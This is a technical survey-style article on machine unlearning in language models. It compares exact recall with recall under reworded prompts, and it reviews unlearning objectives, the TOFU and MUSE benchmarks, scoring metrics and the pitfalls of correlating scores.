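# Exact recall and robustness to rewording in unlearned language models

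## What unlearning is, and what exact recall and generalisation mean

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some chosen content, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it began with privacy law, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and companies that have already trained models on those data need a way to comply. Researchers have since applied the same tools to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace the early work to exact methods, such as splitting the training data into shards so that a deletion request meant retraining only one part. Such methods are too expensive for large language models, so current methods are approximate. They briefly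 fine-tune the finished model with an objective that makes the unwanted content less likely.

A single test prompt reveals little about what this fine-tuning has done. Suppose a model has learned about an invented novelist, Maren Oskeli, from the question "Where was Maren Oskeli born?" and the answer "Maren Oskeli was born in Valparaíso, Chile." After unlearning, a tester can ask for the birthplace in several ways:

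- in the training wording, "Where was Maren Oskeli born?"
- in a paraphrase, "Which city is the novelist Maren Oskeli originally from?"
- with typing errors, "Wher was Maren Oskelli bron?"
- as a multiple-choice item, "Maren Oskeli's birthplace is (A) Bergen, (B) Valparaíso, (C) Osaka, (D) Tunis"

Exact recall means producing the training answer from the training wording. Reworded recall means producing the same information from a paraphrase, a misspelt question or another format. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) make much the same distinction between "exact memorization" and "knowledge memorization" in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. It is not yet known whether a model that has lost exact recall has also lost reworded recall, and if so, why.

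### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The forget set contains the examples the model should forget, here the question and answer about Oskeli. The retain set contains examples on which its behaviour should stay the same, such as questions about other novelists. The standard for success is the retrained reference, a model trained on everything except the forget set.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate a formal version of this standard that Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the weights that training on data $D$ produces, $S$ the forget set, and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning algorithm. For every set $R$ of possible weights,

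$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody could reliably tell from the weights whether the developer had retrained the model or unlearned the content. The definition compares distributions because two training runs with different random seeds never end at quite the same weights.

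Training the reference for a commercial model is too expensive, so benchmarks use models fine-tuned on the content to be forgotten. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) started with base models that had not seen the material and fine-tuned each one twice, once on the forget and retain sets together and once on the retain set alone, which produced the reference. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the true continuation of a news article, the model scored 58.4 before unlearning and the reference scored 20.8. Some continuations are easy to guess without having seen the article, so an unlearned model that scores 0 has overshot.

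### What the objectives push down

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the ones before it. Ordinary training raises this probability. Gradient ascent reverses that on the forget set $D_f$ by minimising

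$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

A log-probability has no floor, so the push continues long after the answer has become vanishingly unlikely, and the damage spreads to unrelated text. Gradient difference adds a counterweight in the form of ordinary training on the retain set $D_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

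where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO, which adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats the forget answer as the worse one and supplies no better one. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, and let $r = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$ be the change in the answer's log-probability since unlearning began. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta > 0$,

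$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta r)\right].$$

This differs from gradient ascent in how it weights each example, which contributes $2\sigma(\beta r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the gradient. At the start, $r = 0$ and the factor $2\sigma(\beta r)$ equals 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. The factor shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues used, it is about 0.013 once the log-probability has dropped by 50. In the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, the factor stays at 1, so NPO reduces to gradient ascent, as Lizzo and Heck note.

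The point at which NPO's push fades depends on how likely each answer was in the original model, and also on its length, because a long answer can lose a lot of total log-probability through small changes per token. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) diagnosed this as a bias from the reference model and proposed SimNPO, which drops the comparison and uses the average over tokens instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{T} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \delta\right)\right].$$

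Here $\delta$ is a margin (unrelated to the $\delta$ in the formal definition above) that shifts the point at which the push fades. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) adds a retain term to both NPO and SimNPO, while *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) presents SimNPO as working without one. This difference matters when comparing results, because the retain term does much to keep the model usable.

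RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. One part of its loss moves the activations for forget-set text, at a chosen layer, towards a fixed random vector. The other part keeps the activations for retain-set text close to their values in the original model. The loss does not include the probability of the answer. When that probability falls, it is because the later layers now receive input that has little to do with the text.

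None of these formulas includes the paraphrase, the misspelt question or the multiple-choice item about Oskeli. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of one wording of the answer after one wording of the prompt. If the model also stops answering the other three prompts, that is a side effect of changing weights that all four prompts share. As Di Gennaro and colleagues point out, the losses also don't specify what the model should produce instead. A model could reach a low loss on the Oskeli pair by replying that she "comes from Valparaíso".

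### TOFU and MUSE

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks that appeared in 2024. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictional authors from attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions. Each author has 20 question-and-answer pairs, for a total of 4,000. Testers fine-tune a model on the whole collection and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). The remaining authors form the retain set, and further questions about real authors and general world facts test for wider damage. Because the authors are invented, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data.

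Maini and colleagues raised the problem of rewording when they warned that an algorithm might change the model's output only for a particular query and others close to it. Their test rewords the answers but keeps the questions used in training, so Dorna and colleagues later switched to paraphrased questions.

MUSE uses real text. Its News part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, divided at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. In its Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is a collection of fan-written wiki articles about the same stories. Each part comes as raw text, for testing whether the model can continue a passage word for word, and as questions that GPT-4 wrote about the passages. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because continuing a passage and answering a question about it are different tasks, and a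 model can be good at one and poor at the other for reasons unrelated to unlearning. TOFU with paraphrased questions isolates rewording better, but its facts are artificial and its texts are short.

Both benchmarks are still in use. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) ran six unlearning methods on TOFU, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tested its method on both parts of MUSE.

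### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Papers on unlearning use "generalisation" in two conflicting senses. It can mean that the model still answers reworded prompts, which is a sign of robust knowledge and usually undesirable after unlearning. It can also mean that the forgetting extends to reworded prompts, which is usually the goal. The neighbouring field of model editing, where researchers overwrite a fact instead of deleting it, also uses the second sense. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, which should also change how the model completes a differently worded sentence about the tower.

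These two usages describe the same measurement. Suppose a model answers 90% of paraphrased questions about the forgotten authors before unlearning and 30% afterwards. One paper can report that a third of the model's recall on paraphrased questions survived, and another that forgetting carried over to two thirds of it.

General ability on unrelated tasks, which benchmarks call utility, has to be measured separately, alongside exact recall and generalisation. This is because a collapsed model, one so damaged that it fails on both forget and retain prompts, shows perfect forgetting however the prompts are worded. In the MUSE results of Lee and colleagues, plain gradient ascent scored 0 on verbatim text and 0 on questions about both the forget set and the retain set.

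### Three hypotheses about what changed

When a model no longer names Valparaíso, it may have lost a stored mapping, meaning the link from that one question to that one answer. It may have lost the underlying knowledge that supports correct answers in many wordings. Or the information may still be in the weights while something keeps it out of the output, which is suppression. These predict different things:

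| Hypothesis | Exact prompt | Reworded prompts | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored mapping removed | Training answer gone | Correct about as often as before | Little to recover; the information is still in use |
| Underlying knowledge removed | Falls to the level of the retrained reference | Fall to the level of the retrained reference | No faster than the reference would learn the fact for the first time |
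| Output suppressed | Falls | Fall as far as the suppression reaches | Fast, after little further training |

Unlearning should affect exact and reworded recall differently if it removes mappings, but reduce both if it removes knowledge. Both also fall if unlearning suppresses output broadly enough, so comparing prompts alone cannot distinguish removal from suppression. That requires testing whether the knowledge can be recovered or examining the model's internals.

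The stored-mapping hypothesis fits long passages better than short facts, because reciting a page and knowing what happens on it are plainly different abilities. With a short fact, a model that kept its general knowledge of Oskeli and lost only the link from the training question should still be able to answer that question the way it answers a paraphrase. It might not reproduce the training phrasing, but it should still name the city. A model that names Valparaíso for every wording except the original has probably acquired a block on that wording, which is a narrow form of suppression.

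Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, draw a similar distinction between existing methods. They classify methods by what their designers intended, with gradient ascent and NPO as "removal-intended" unlearning and RMU as "suppression-intended". They leave open whether gradient ascent removes anything, and note work suggesting that many removal methods behave like suppression.

### Untraining and unlearning

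Triantafillou and colleagues show that whether reworded recall should fall, as assumed so far, depends on which of two problems the developer is solving. *Untraining* removes the influence of the given examples, and is judged against the reference model trained on $D \setminus S$. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour or concept that the examples represent. It is judged against a model trained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is the set of all training examples that show the behaviour. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both.

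For untraining, the right amount of forgetting on a reworded prompt has an exact expression, which they take from work by Kulynych and colleagues. The cross-influence of a training example $i$ on another example $j$ is

$$\Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j],$$

the difference that training on $i$ makes to the chance of getting $j$ right. Let $i$ be the Oskeli pair and $j$ the paraphrase. If models trained with the pair answer the paraphrase 80% of the time and models trained without it 5%, untraining should remove 75 points of reworded recall. If an interview elsewhere in the training data also mentions Valparaíso, models trained without the pair may still manage 78%. Then untraining should leave reworded recall almost untouched, and exact recall of the city too, while unlearning should remove both.

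In TOFU the two problems coincide. All 20 questions about an author go into the forget set together and no other text mentions the author, so the reference can do no better than chance, and recall on reworded questions should fall to that level (about 25% for a four-option item). The two problems would differ if someone wanted to delete only the birthplace question and keep the other 19, a case Maini and colleagues left for future work.

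MUSE Books is less clear-cut, because the wiki articles in the retain set cover the same plots as the novels. The reference model scores 28.9 on questions about the books, against 59.4 for the model before unlearning. The wiki articles may explain some of the 28.9, but the News reference model scores 33.1 with only other news articles to draw on, so chance overlap in wording probably accounts for a good part of both reference scores. Either way, an unlearned model that scores 0 on these questions has lost more than removing the novels would justify.

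Outside the benchmarks, whether a result counts as a success depends on the purpose of the removal. A publisher who objects to a model reciting its books is objecting to exact recall, and Triantafillou and colleagues classify the removal of such text as untraining. A developer who wants a model to lose dangerous knowledge can supply only a sample of it, and has failed if a paraphrase brings the knowledge back. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the target sentence but still produced paraphrases of it. That is a failure if the goal was unlearning, as in the developer's case, but if the goal was untraining, it depends on whether the retrained reference would also have produced those paraphrases.

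## How recall, rewording and their correlation are measured

The way a tester scores exact and reworded recall partly determines whether the two fall together. Some scores compare the text a model writes with the training answer, while others use the probabilities the model gives to the words of that answer. The two kinds of score can disagree sharply even on one short sentence.

### Scoring one answer

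For example, a model might be trained to answer the question "Where was Maren Oskeli born?" with "Maren Oskeli was born in Valparaíso, Chile." For simplicity, we count each word as one token, so this answer has $T = 7$ tokens. After unlearning, the model might reply "Maren Oskeli was born in Bergen, Norway."

For scores based on probability, the tester uses teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the training answer and recording what it predicts at each position, given the correct words so far. Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to each of the first five words, 0.02 to "Valparaíso", and 0.8 to "Chile" after "Valparaíso".

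Answer probability is the product of these numbers, about 0.0094. Because products shrink with length, benchmarks usually take the geometric mean:

$$P(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/T} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}.$$

Here that comes to 0.51, although the model gives the right city a 2% chance.

Exact memorization is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the training token:

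$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\right].$$

The model gets everything right except "Valparaíso", so it scores 6/7, or 0.86. Despite its name, this metric does not require the model to reproduce the answer. Di Gennaro and colleagues instead use the same phrase for the overlap between the training answer and the model's own reply to the original question.

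Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\min\left\{k : \text{given } x \text{ and } y_1, \dots, y_k, \text{ the model produces } y_{k+1}, \dots, y_T\right\}.$$

The model needs the first six words before it can add "Chile", so it scores 1/7, or 0.14. Before unlearning, it would have needed none of them and scored 1.

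ROUGE-L compares the model's own reply $\hat{y}$ with the training answer by the length of their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(\hat{y}, y)}{|y|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{LCS}(\hat{y}, y)}{|\hat{y}|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

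The reply about Bergen, the wrong city, shares "Maren Oskeli was born in" with the training answer, so its ROUGE-L recall is 5/7, or 0.71. The correct reply, "She comes from Valparaíso", shares only one word, so its recall is 0.14.

This happens with real models too. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, trained one vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) to memorise a set of invented biographies, and a reference model only on other biographies. On naming the right person, the first model scored 0.622 and the reference scored 0.000. On word overlap, they scored 0.452 and 0.276. The reference's 0.276 came from phrases that most biographies share. For the same reason, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, score only the tokens that carry the fact. In the Oskeli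 example, scoring only "Valparaíso" would lower the probability from 0.51 to 0.02.

MUSE applies ROUGE-L in two ways. Let $g(\cdot)$ be the text that the model generates. For its verbatim score, the tester gives the model the first $\ell$ tokens of a training passage $x$ and compares the continuation with the real one. For its knowledge score, the tester asks a question $q$ about a passage and compares the reply with a short reference answer $a$:

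$$\text{VerbMem} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{ROUGE-L}\left(g(x_{\le \ell}),\, x_{> \ell}\right)\right], \qquad \text{KnowMem} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\left[\text{ROUGE-L}\left(g(q),\, a\right)\right].$$

Papers usually multiply both by 100. A tester can also compute the knowledge score on questions about the retain set to measure the model's remaining ability on the same kind of task.

### Rewording the question and rewording the answer

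A paraphrased question tests whether the model can recall the fact when the question is worded differently. A paraphrased answer keeps the training question and tests whether the model still assigns the fact a high probability when the answer is worded differently. A model that blocks the fact only for the training question could fail the paraphrased-answer test and pass the paraphrased-question test.

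TOFU's truth ratio belongs to the second kind. It keeps the training question $x$ and compares a reworded correct answer $\tilde{y}$ with a set $\mathcal{W}$ of wrong answers in similar wording:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} P(w \mid x)}{P(\tilde{y} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the model gives "Oskeli's birthplace is Valparaíso, Chile" a length-normalised probability of 0.40, and gives the false versions with Bergen, Osaka and Tunis 0.48, 0.40 and 0.32. The false versions average 0.40, so the ratio of their average to the true version's probability is 1.0, meaning the true version is no more probable than the average false one. If the true version had 0.80 before unlearning and the false ones averaged 0.20, the ratio was 0.25. Because the sentences share a template, the ratio cancels much of the template's effect on their probabilities, which plain answer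 probability still includes.

TOFU calls the wrong answers "perturbed answers". These answers contain different facts, but the prompt is unchanged. The term can be confusing because elsewhere in this literature a perturbed input is a prompt with typing errors or swapped words.

The label "paraphrased" also needs to be read carefully. Di Gennaro and colleagues report a P-ROUGE score, which they describe as a test with paraphrased questions. They also call it one of TOFU's built-in metrics, but that is true only of Dorna and colleagues' revised version of the benchmark.

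| Test | What the model receives | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact memorization, extraction strength, answer probability and ROUGE-L on TOFU | Training question | Training answer |
| Truth ratio | Training question | Reworded correct answer against wrong answers |
| Paraphrased question | Reworded question | Training answer |
| MUSE verbatim score | Opening of a training passage | Rest of the passage |
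| MUSE knowledge score | New question about a passage | Short answer |

### How well the metrics detect knowledge

Dorna and colleagues tested whether twelve metrics respond to knowledge or to something else, using models whose training history they knew. They fine-tuned 30 one-billion-parameter models on data that included 400 TOFU forget examples, sometimes as questions and answers and sometimes as biographies or paraphrases. They trained another 30 models on similar data without those facts.

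They define a metric's *faithfulness* as the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model from the first group than to a randomly chosen model from the second. This probability is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A metric that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

*Robustness* concerns unlearned models that seem to have forgotten. Dorna and colleagues disturbed about 400 of them in two ways and checked whether the verdict held. One was quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, here four bits. The other was relearning, which means fine-tuning on the forget set again. Let $m$ and $m'$ be the score before and after, with higher values meaning more knowledge, and let $\Delta = m' - m$. In the form in which Lee, Kim and Jo restate them, the original robustness scores are

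$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the gain of the retrained reference and $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ that of the unlearned model. If relearning raises the unlearned model by 40 points and the reference by 10, then $R = 0.25$. The unlearned model picked up the facts much faster than a model that was meeting them for the first time, so the low score before relearning had missed something. Dorna and colleagues left out models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, and also those that a metric did not count as unlearned in the first place.

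Lee, Kim and Jo extended the test to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models in 2026, again on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter model. They objected that the original formulas penalise a score only when it rises. Quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows, and the old formula counts that as stability. Their versions penalise movement in both directions:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{ref}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ref}}|}.$$

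The table shows results for the relevant output-based metrics. Each robustness value is the harmonic mean of the quantization and relearning scores. The two robustness columns are not directly comparable because the formulas changed.

| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Robustness, 2025 | Robustness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.891 | 0.79 | 0.859 |
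| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.817 | 0.72 | 0.750 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.59 | 0.379 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.65 | 0.757 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.707 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.64 | 0.333 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.832 | 0.61 | 0.119 |

The paraphrased versions of the metrics are not better across the board, even though they depend less on one wording. Paraphrasing raises the faithfulness of ROUGE by about 0.1 in both studies and lowers that of probability by about the same amount. The pattern reverses for robustness. In the 2026 test, paraphrased probability scored 0.90 on relearning, while paraphrased ROUGE scored only 0.06. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute the instability of the ROUGE scores to knowledge left in the unlearned models, which let the models write the answers again after one pass through the data.

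Comparing a drop in probability on the original wording with a drop in ROUGE on the paraphrase changes both the metric and the wording, and the choice of metric may matter as much as the wording. Using the same metric for exact and reworded recall is fairer, although the original and the paraphrase still differ in how well they detect knowledge.

Extraction strength did well in both studies, even though it uses the training wording and some of the models that had the knowledge had learned it from biographies or paraphrases. A token-level score can apparently detect a fact in one form when the model learned it in another.

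However, faithfulness is measured on 60 models that had either learned the facts or never been trained on them, and none had gone through unlearning. A metric could separate those two groups perfectly and still miss a fact that an unlearned model has suppressed. This is one reason to look inside the model, and Lee, Kim and Jo's own metric, which compares internal activations, had the best overall score in the 2026 test.

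### Changing the prompt by degrees

Some tests move away from the training wording in small steps, rather than using a single paraphrase, and record how performance changes. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, build on what they call the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, which is that recall of memorised text breaks down abruptly under small changes to the prompt, while performance based on general patterns declines gradually. As an illustration, they had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a BBC text too recent for its training data. As they corrupted the prompt more, performance dropped abruptly on the poem and gradually on the news text.

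Their measure is the largest drop between neighbouring levels of perturbation. If $m_j$ is average performance at level $j$,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1}).$$

A model that scores 0.95, 0.40, 0.37 and 0.35 at successive levels has a sensitivity of 0.55. One that scores 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.35 loses the same total but has a sensitivity of 0.20. To reduce noise, Djiré and colleagues sampled three answers at each level and repeated the whole procedure three times.

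The researchers tested eight open models that write or analyse code on 19 benchmarks. Sensitivity reached 0.8 for the model StarCoder on a set of programming problems called APPS, and stayed below 0.3 for summarising code. It was also low on two benchmarks long suspected of leaking into training data. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, it was between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, which contains security patches, it stayed below 0.1. The researchers interpret these results as a sign that the models generalise on such data.

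High sensitivity can be a sign of memorisation, but Djiré and colleagues note that it can also mean the model never learned enough to handle the altered problem. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model has a sensitivity of zero whether it gets every version right or every version wrong.

None of these models had undergone unlearning, and the formula would need changes before it could be used on models that had. A collapsed model would look perfectly robust. If unlearning blocked only one wording, the curve would rise as the prompt moved away from the training question, and the formula would miss this because it takes only the largest drop. The whole curve, before and after unlearning, is more informative than the formula's single number.

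*REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) tests unlearned models on a text and on variants of it. The variants are made by randomly replacing tokens with others nearby in the embedding space of GPT-2, an older language model. In the detailed results, each token had a 30% chance of being replaced by one of its 20 nearest neighbours, and each text got 15 variants. *REMIND* measures the unlearned model's loss (how badly it predicts the text) on the original and every variant, then computes 14 features from these losses, including the mean, the spread and the steepest change. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses the features to sort texts into forgotten, retained and holdout (never seen).

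The loss was flatter around forgotten texts than around the other two kinds. This suggests that unlearning changes how a model responds to nearby inputs as well as to the text in the forget set. On average, the classifier reached an AUC of about 0.83 for the three-way task on original texts and about 0.75 on rephrased ones. ROUGE-L, the best of the simpler scores, reached 0.62 and 0.58.

The scores behind these averages vary widely. The highest, close to 1, came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Cohen and colleagues used its test set because it has no holdout set, so some of the success may come from telling one kind of document from another. On the benchmarks most relevant here, with models unlearned by SimNPO, the AUC for picking out forgotten texts was close to chance for 5% of TOFU (0.54 to 0.58) and MUSE Books (0.57 to 0.59). It was higher for 10% of TOFU (0.75 to 0.79)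 and MUSE News (0.71 to 0.83).

Even where REMIND works, it detects only whether a model has unlearned a text, while a paraphrase test detects whether the model can still produce the fact. REMIND's variants also change both the context and the text that the model has to predict. A token close to "Valparaíso" may well be another city, which would change the claim.

### What to correlate

Once a tester has an exact score and a reworded score, there are several things to correlate them across, and the answers can differ.

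For one unlearned model, the correlation across questions shows whether the questions that lost exact recall also lost reworded recall. This correlation comes closest to distinguishing the loss of a stored mapping from the loss of underlying knowledge. It should be calculated from the change in each score since before unlearning, because easy facts score high on both tests whatever the method does, which can make the raw scores correlate.

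Across the checkpoints of a single unlearning run, exact recall and reworded recall usually both fall. Any two quantities that fall steadily over time correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The timing of the declines is therefore more informative than their correlation, for example whether exact recall reaches the reference level while reworded recall has barely fallen.

When the correlation is computed across methods, each point is one unlearning method, often averaged over several runs. This correlation is easy to compute from published tables, but the tables seldom have more than ten rows, and the methods differ in how strongly they change the model as well as in what they change.

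The correlation can be measured across models that differ in size, learning rate or random seed, with each model as one point. Di Gennaro and colleagues, for example, compared exact and paraphrased scores across model sizes. This gives more points, but models that share a method and settings are nearly identical.

The correlation can change sign depending on whether it is computed within each model or across models. Suppose a gentle method leaves a model with exact recall of 40% and reworded recall of 60% on one question, and 60% and 40% on another. A harsh method leaves 0% and 20% on the first question, and 20% and 0% on the second. The correlation is $-1$ within each model but $+0.6$ over all four points, because the harsh method lowered both kinds of recall on both questions.

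The usual coefficient is Pearson's. For $n$ pairs of scores $(a_i, b_i)$ with means $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$,

$$r_{ab} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}.$$

It measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and one extreme point can move it a long way. Spearman's coefficient $\rho$ applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures agreement in order and is less sensitive to extremes. Partial correlation asks what is left between two scores once a third, $c$, has been taken into account:

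$$r_{ab \cdot c} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}\, r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ac}^2)(1 - r_{bc}^2)}}.$$

In unlearning the natural third score is performance on the retain set, since general damage lowers exact and reworded recall together.

None of these coefficients measures how far the scores fell, so papers have to report the scores alongside the correlation. For example, if each method has half the exact recall of the one before it but only one point less reworded recall, both measures rank the methods in the same order and Spearman's coefficient is 1.

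### How a correlation can mislead

Collapsed models distort the correlation most because they score near zero on both exact and reworded recall. A few of them among models that have not collapsed can create a strong positive correlation by themselves.

Khan and colleagues documented how far such a mixture can distort a result. They unlearned multiple-choice questions from three vision-language models, using six methods, three learning rates and two benchmarks, which gave 234 unlearned models. For each one they measured accuracy on the forget set ($F$) and on the retain set ($K$), and its distance from a retrained reference:

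$$D = |F - F_{\text{ref}}| + |K - K_{\text{ref}}|.$$

If lower forget accuracy meant better unlearning, $F$ and $D$ should correlate positively. Over all 234 models the Spearman correlation was $-0.51$, so the models with the lowest forget accuracy were generally farthest from the reference. Khan and colleagues then excluded the 64 models with retain accuracy below 0.70. Among the remaining 170, the correlation was $+0.47$, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.69. It stayed positive for any cut-off between 0.60 and 0.80.

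The reversal occurs because the reference model could answer 77% to 85% of the forget questions without having trained on them. Most healthy models were still above that level, so lowering their accuracy brought them closer to the reference. The collapsed models had already fallen far below it and had lost retain accuracy too.

This is a correlation between forget accuracy and distance from a reference, not between exact and reworded recall, and part of it follows from the formula for $D$, which includes $F$. When Khan and colleagues replaced $D$ with the distance between the models' activations, lower forget accuracy went with greater distance even among the healthy models ($-0.57$). The change of sign therefore holds for this measure of success but not for every other. Three random seeds of the same method and learning rate are not independent evidence, so for the benchmarks with 54 models,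 Khan and colleagues computed uncertainty by resampling the 18 configurations.

Floor and ceiling effects can hide a relationship. MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented personal profiles, failed Khan and colleagues' entry check because the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions and the reference 6.2%. All methods must therefore differ within a range of less than 13 points, and with only 100 questions, those differences are about as large as the sampling error. Reworded questions are especially likely to leave too narrow a range. For two of Khan and colleagues' three models, just rotating the answer options cut the gap between the original model and the reference from 18–21 points to 5–11. If a model had hardly any reworded recall before unlearning, unlearning can't remove much of it, and the correlation will be weak however the method works. If exact scores are near their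 maximum before unlearning, they can't show which facts the model knew best.

Scoring the same answer string in both tests creates another problem. Whether the question is "Where was Maren Oskeli born?" or "Which city is the novelist Maren Oskeli originally from?", teacher forcing supplies "Maren Oskeli was born in" before the model predicts "Valparaíso". The two contexts then end in the same words, so the difference between the questions may have little effect on the prediction. Anything that makes this particular sentence less likely lowers both scores. The drop is a real effect of unlearning, but it does not show whether the model could have named the city in a sentence of its own. Scoring only the city's name leaves the template words out of the score, but both contexts still include the same lead-in. Free replies marked for the right city, or multiple-choice items with a different format,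 remove more of the overlap.

Scoring methods also need checking. Khan and colleagues tested a lenient rule that accepted any reply containing the correct letter. Under this rule, an untrained model scored 0.87 when the prompt omitted the answer options, and 0.84 when they designated a wrong letter as correct.

Finally, many studies have no retrained reference, and without one it is unclear which scores count as success. An unlearned model that answers 25% of paraphrased questions correctly may be guessing among four options, or may still know a quarter of the facts. When each point in the correlation is a model, subtracting the reference's score doesn't change Pearson's coefficient, because every point moves by the same amount, but the reference still helps distinguish models that unlearned too little from those that unlearned too much. When each point is a question, subtraction does change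 the coefficient, because the reference can guess some answers and not others. Ranking models may depend less on having a reference. Lee, Kim and Jo found that a version of their internal metric that needs no reference ranked their 150 models in nearly the same order as the full version (Spearman 0.994), but its values no longer showed how close each model had come to the reference.

### A worked example from MUSE News

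Di Gennaro and colleagues' results for seven methods on MUSE News show several of these problems at once. All seven methods start from the same Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters. NPO+KLR is NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain data. MASC, their own method, lowers the training token's score at each position until it no longer dominates the most likely alternatives.

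| Model | Verbatim score, forget set | Knowledge score, forget set | Knowledge score, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.25 | 66.45 | 54.90 |
| Retrained reference | 20.26 | 32.55 | 55.31 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 25.30 | 34.38 |
| MASC | 1.10 | 19.37 | 23.14 |
| NPO+KLR | 6.32 | 51.78 | 44.36 |
| SimNPO | 8.03 | 45.81 | 37.02 |
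| RMU | 27.15 | 47.81 | 41.95 |

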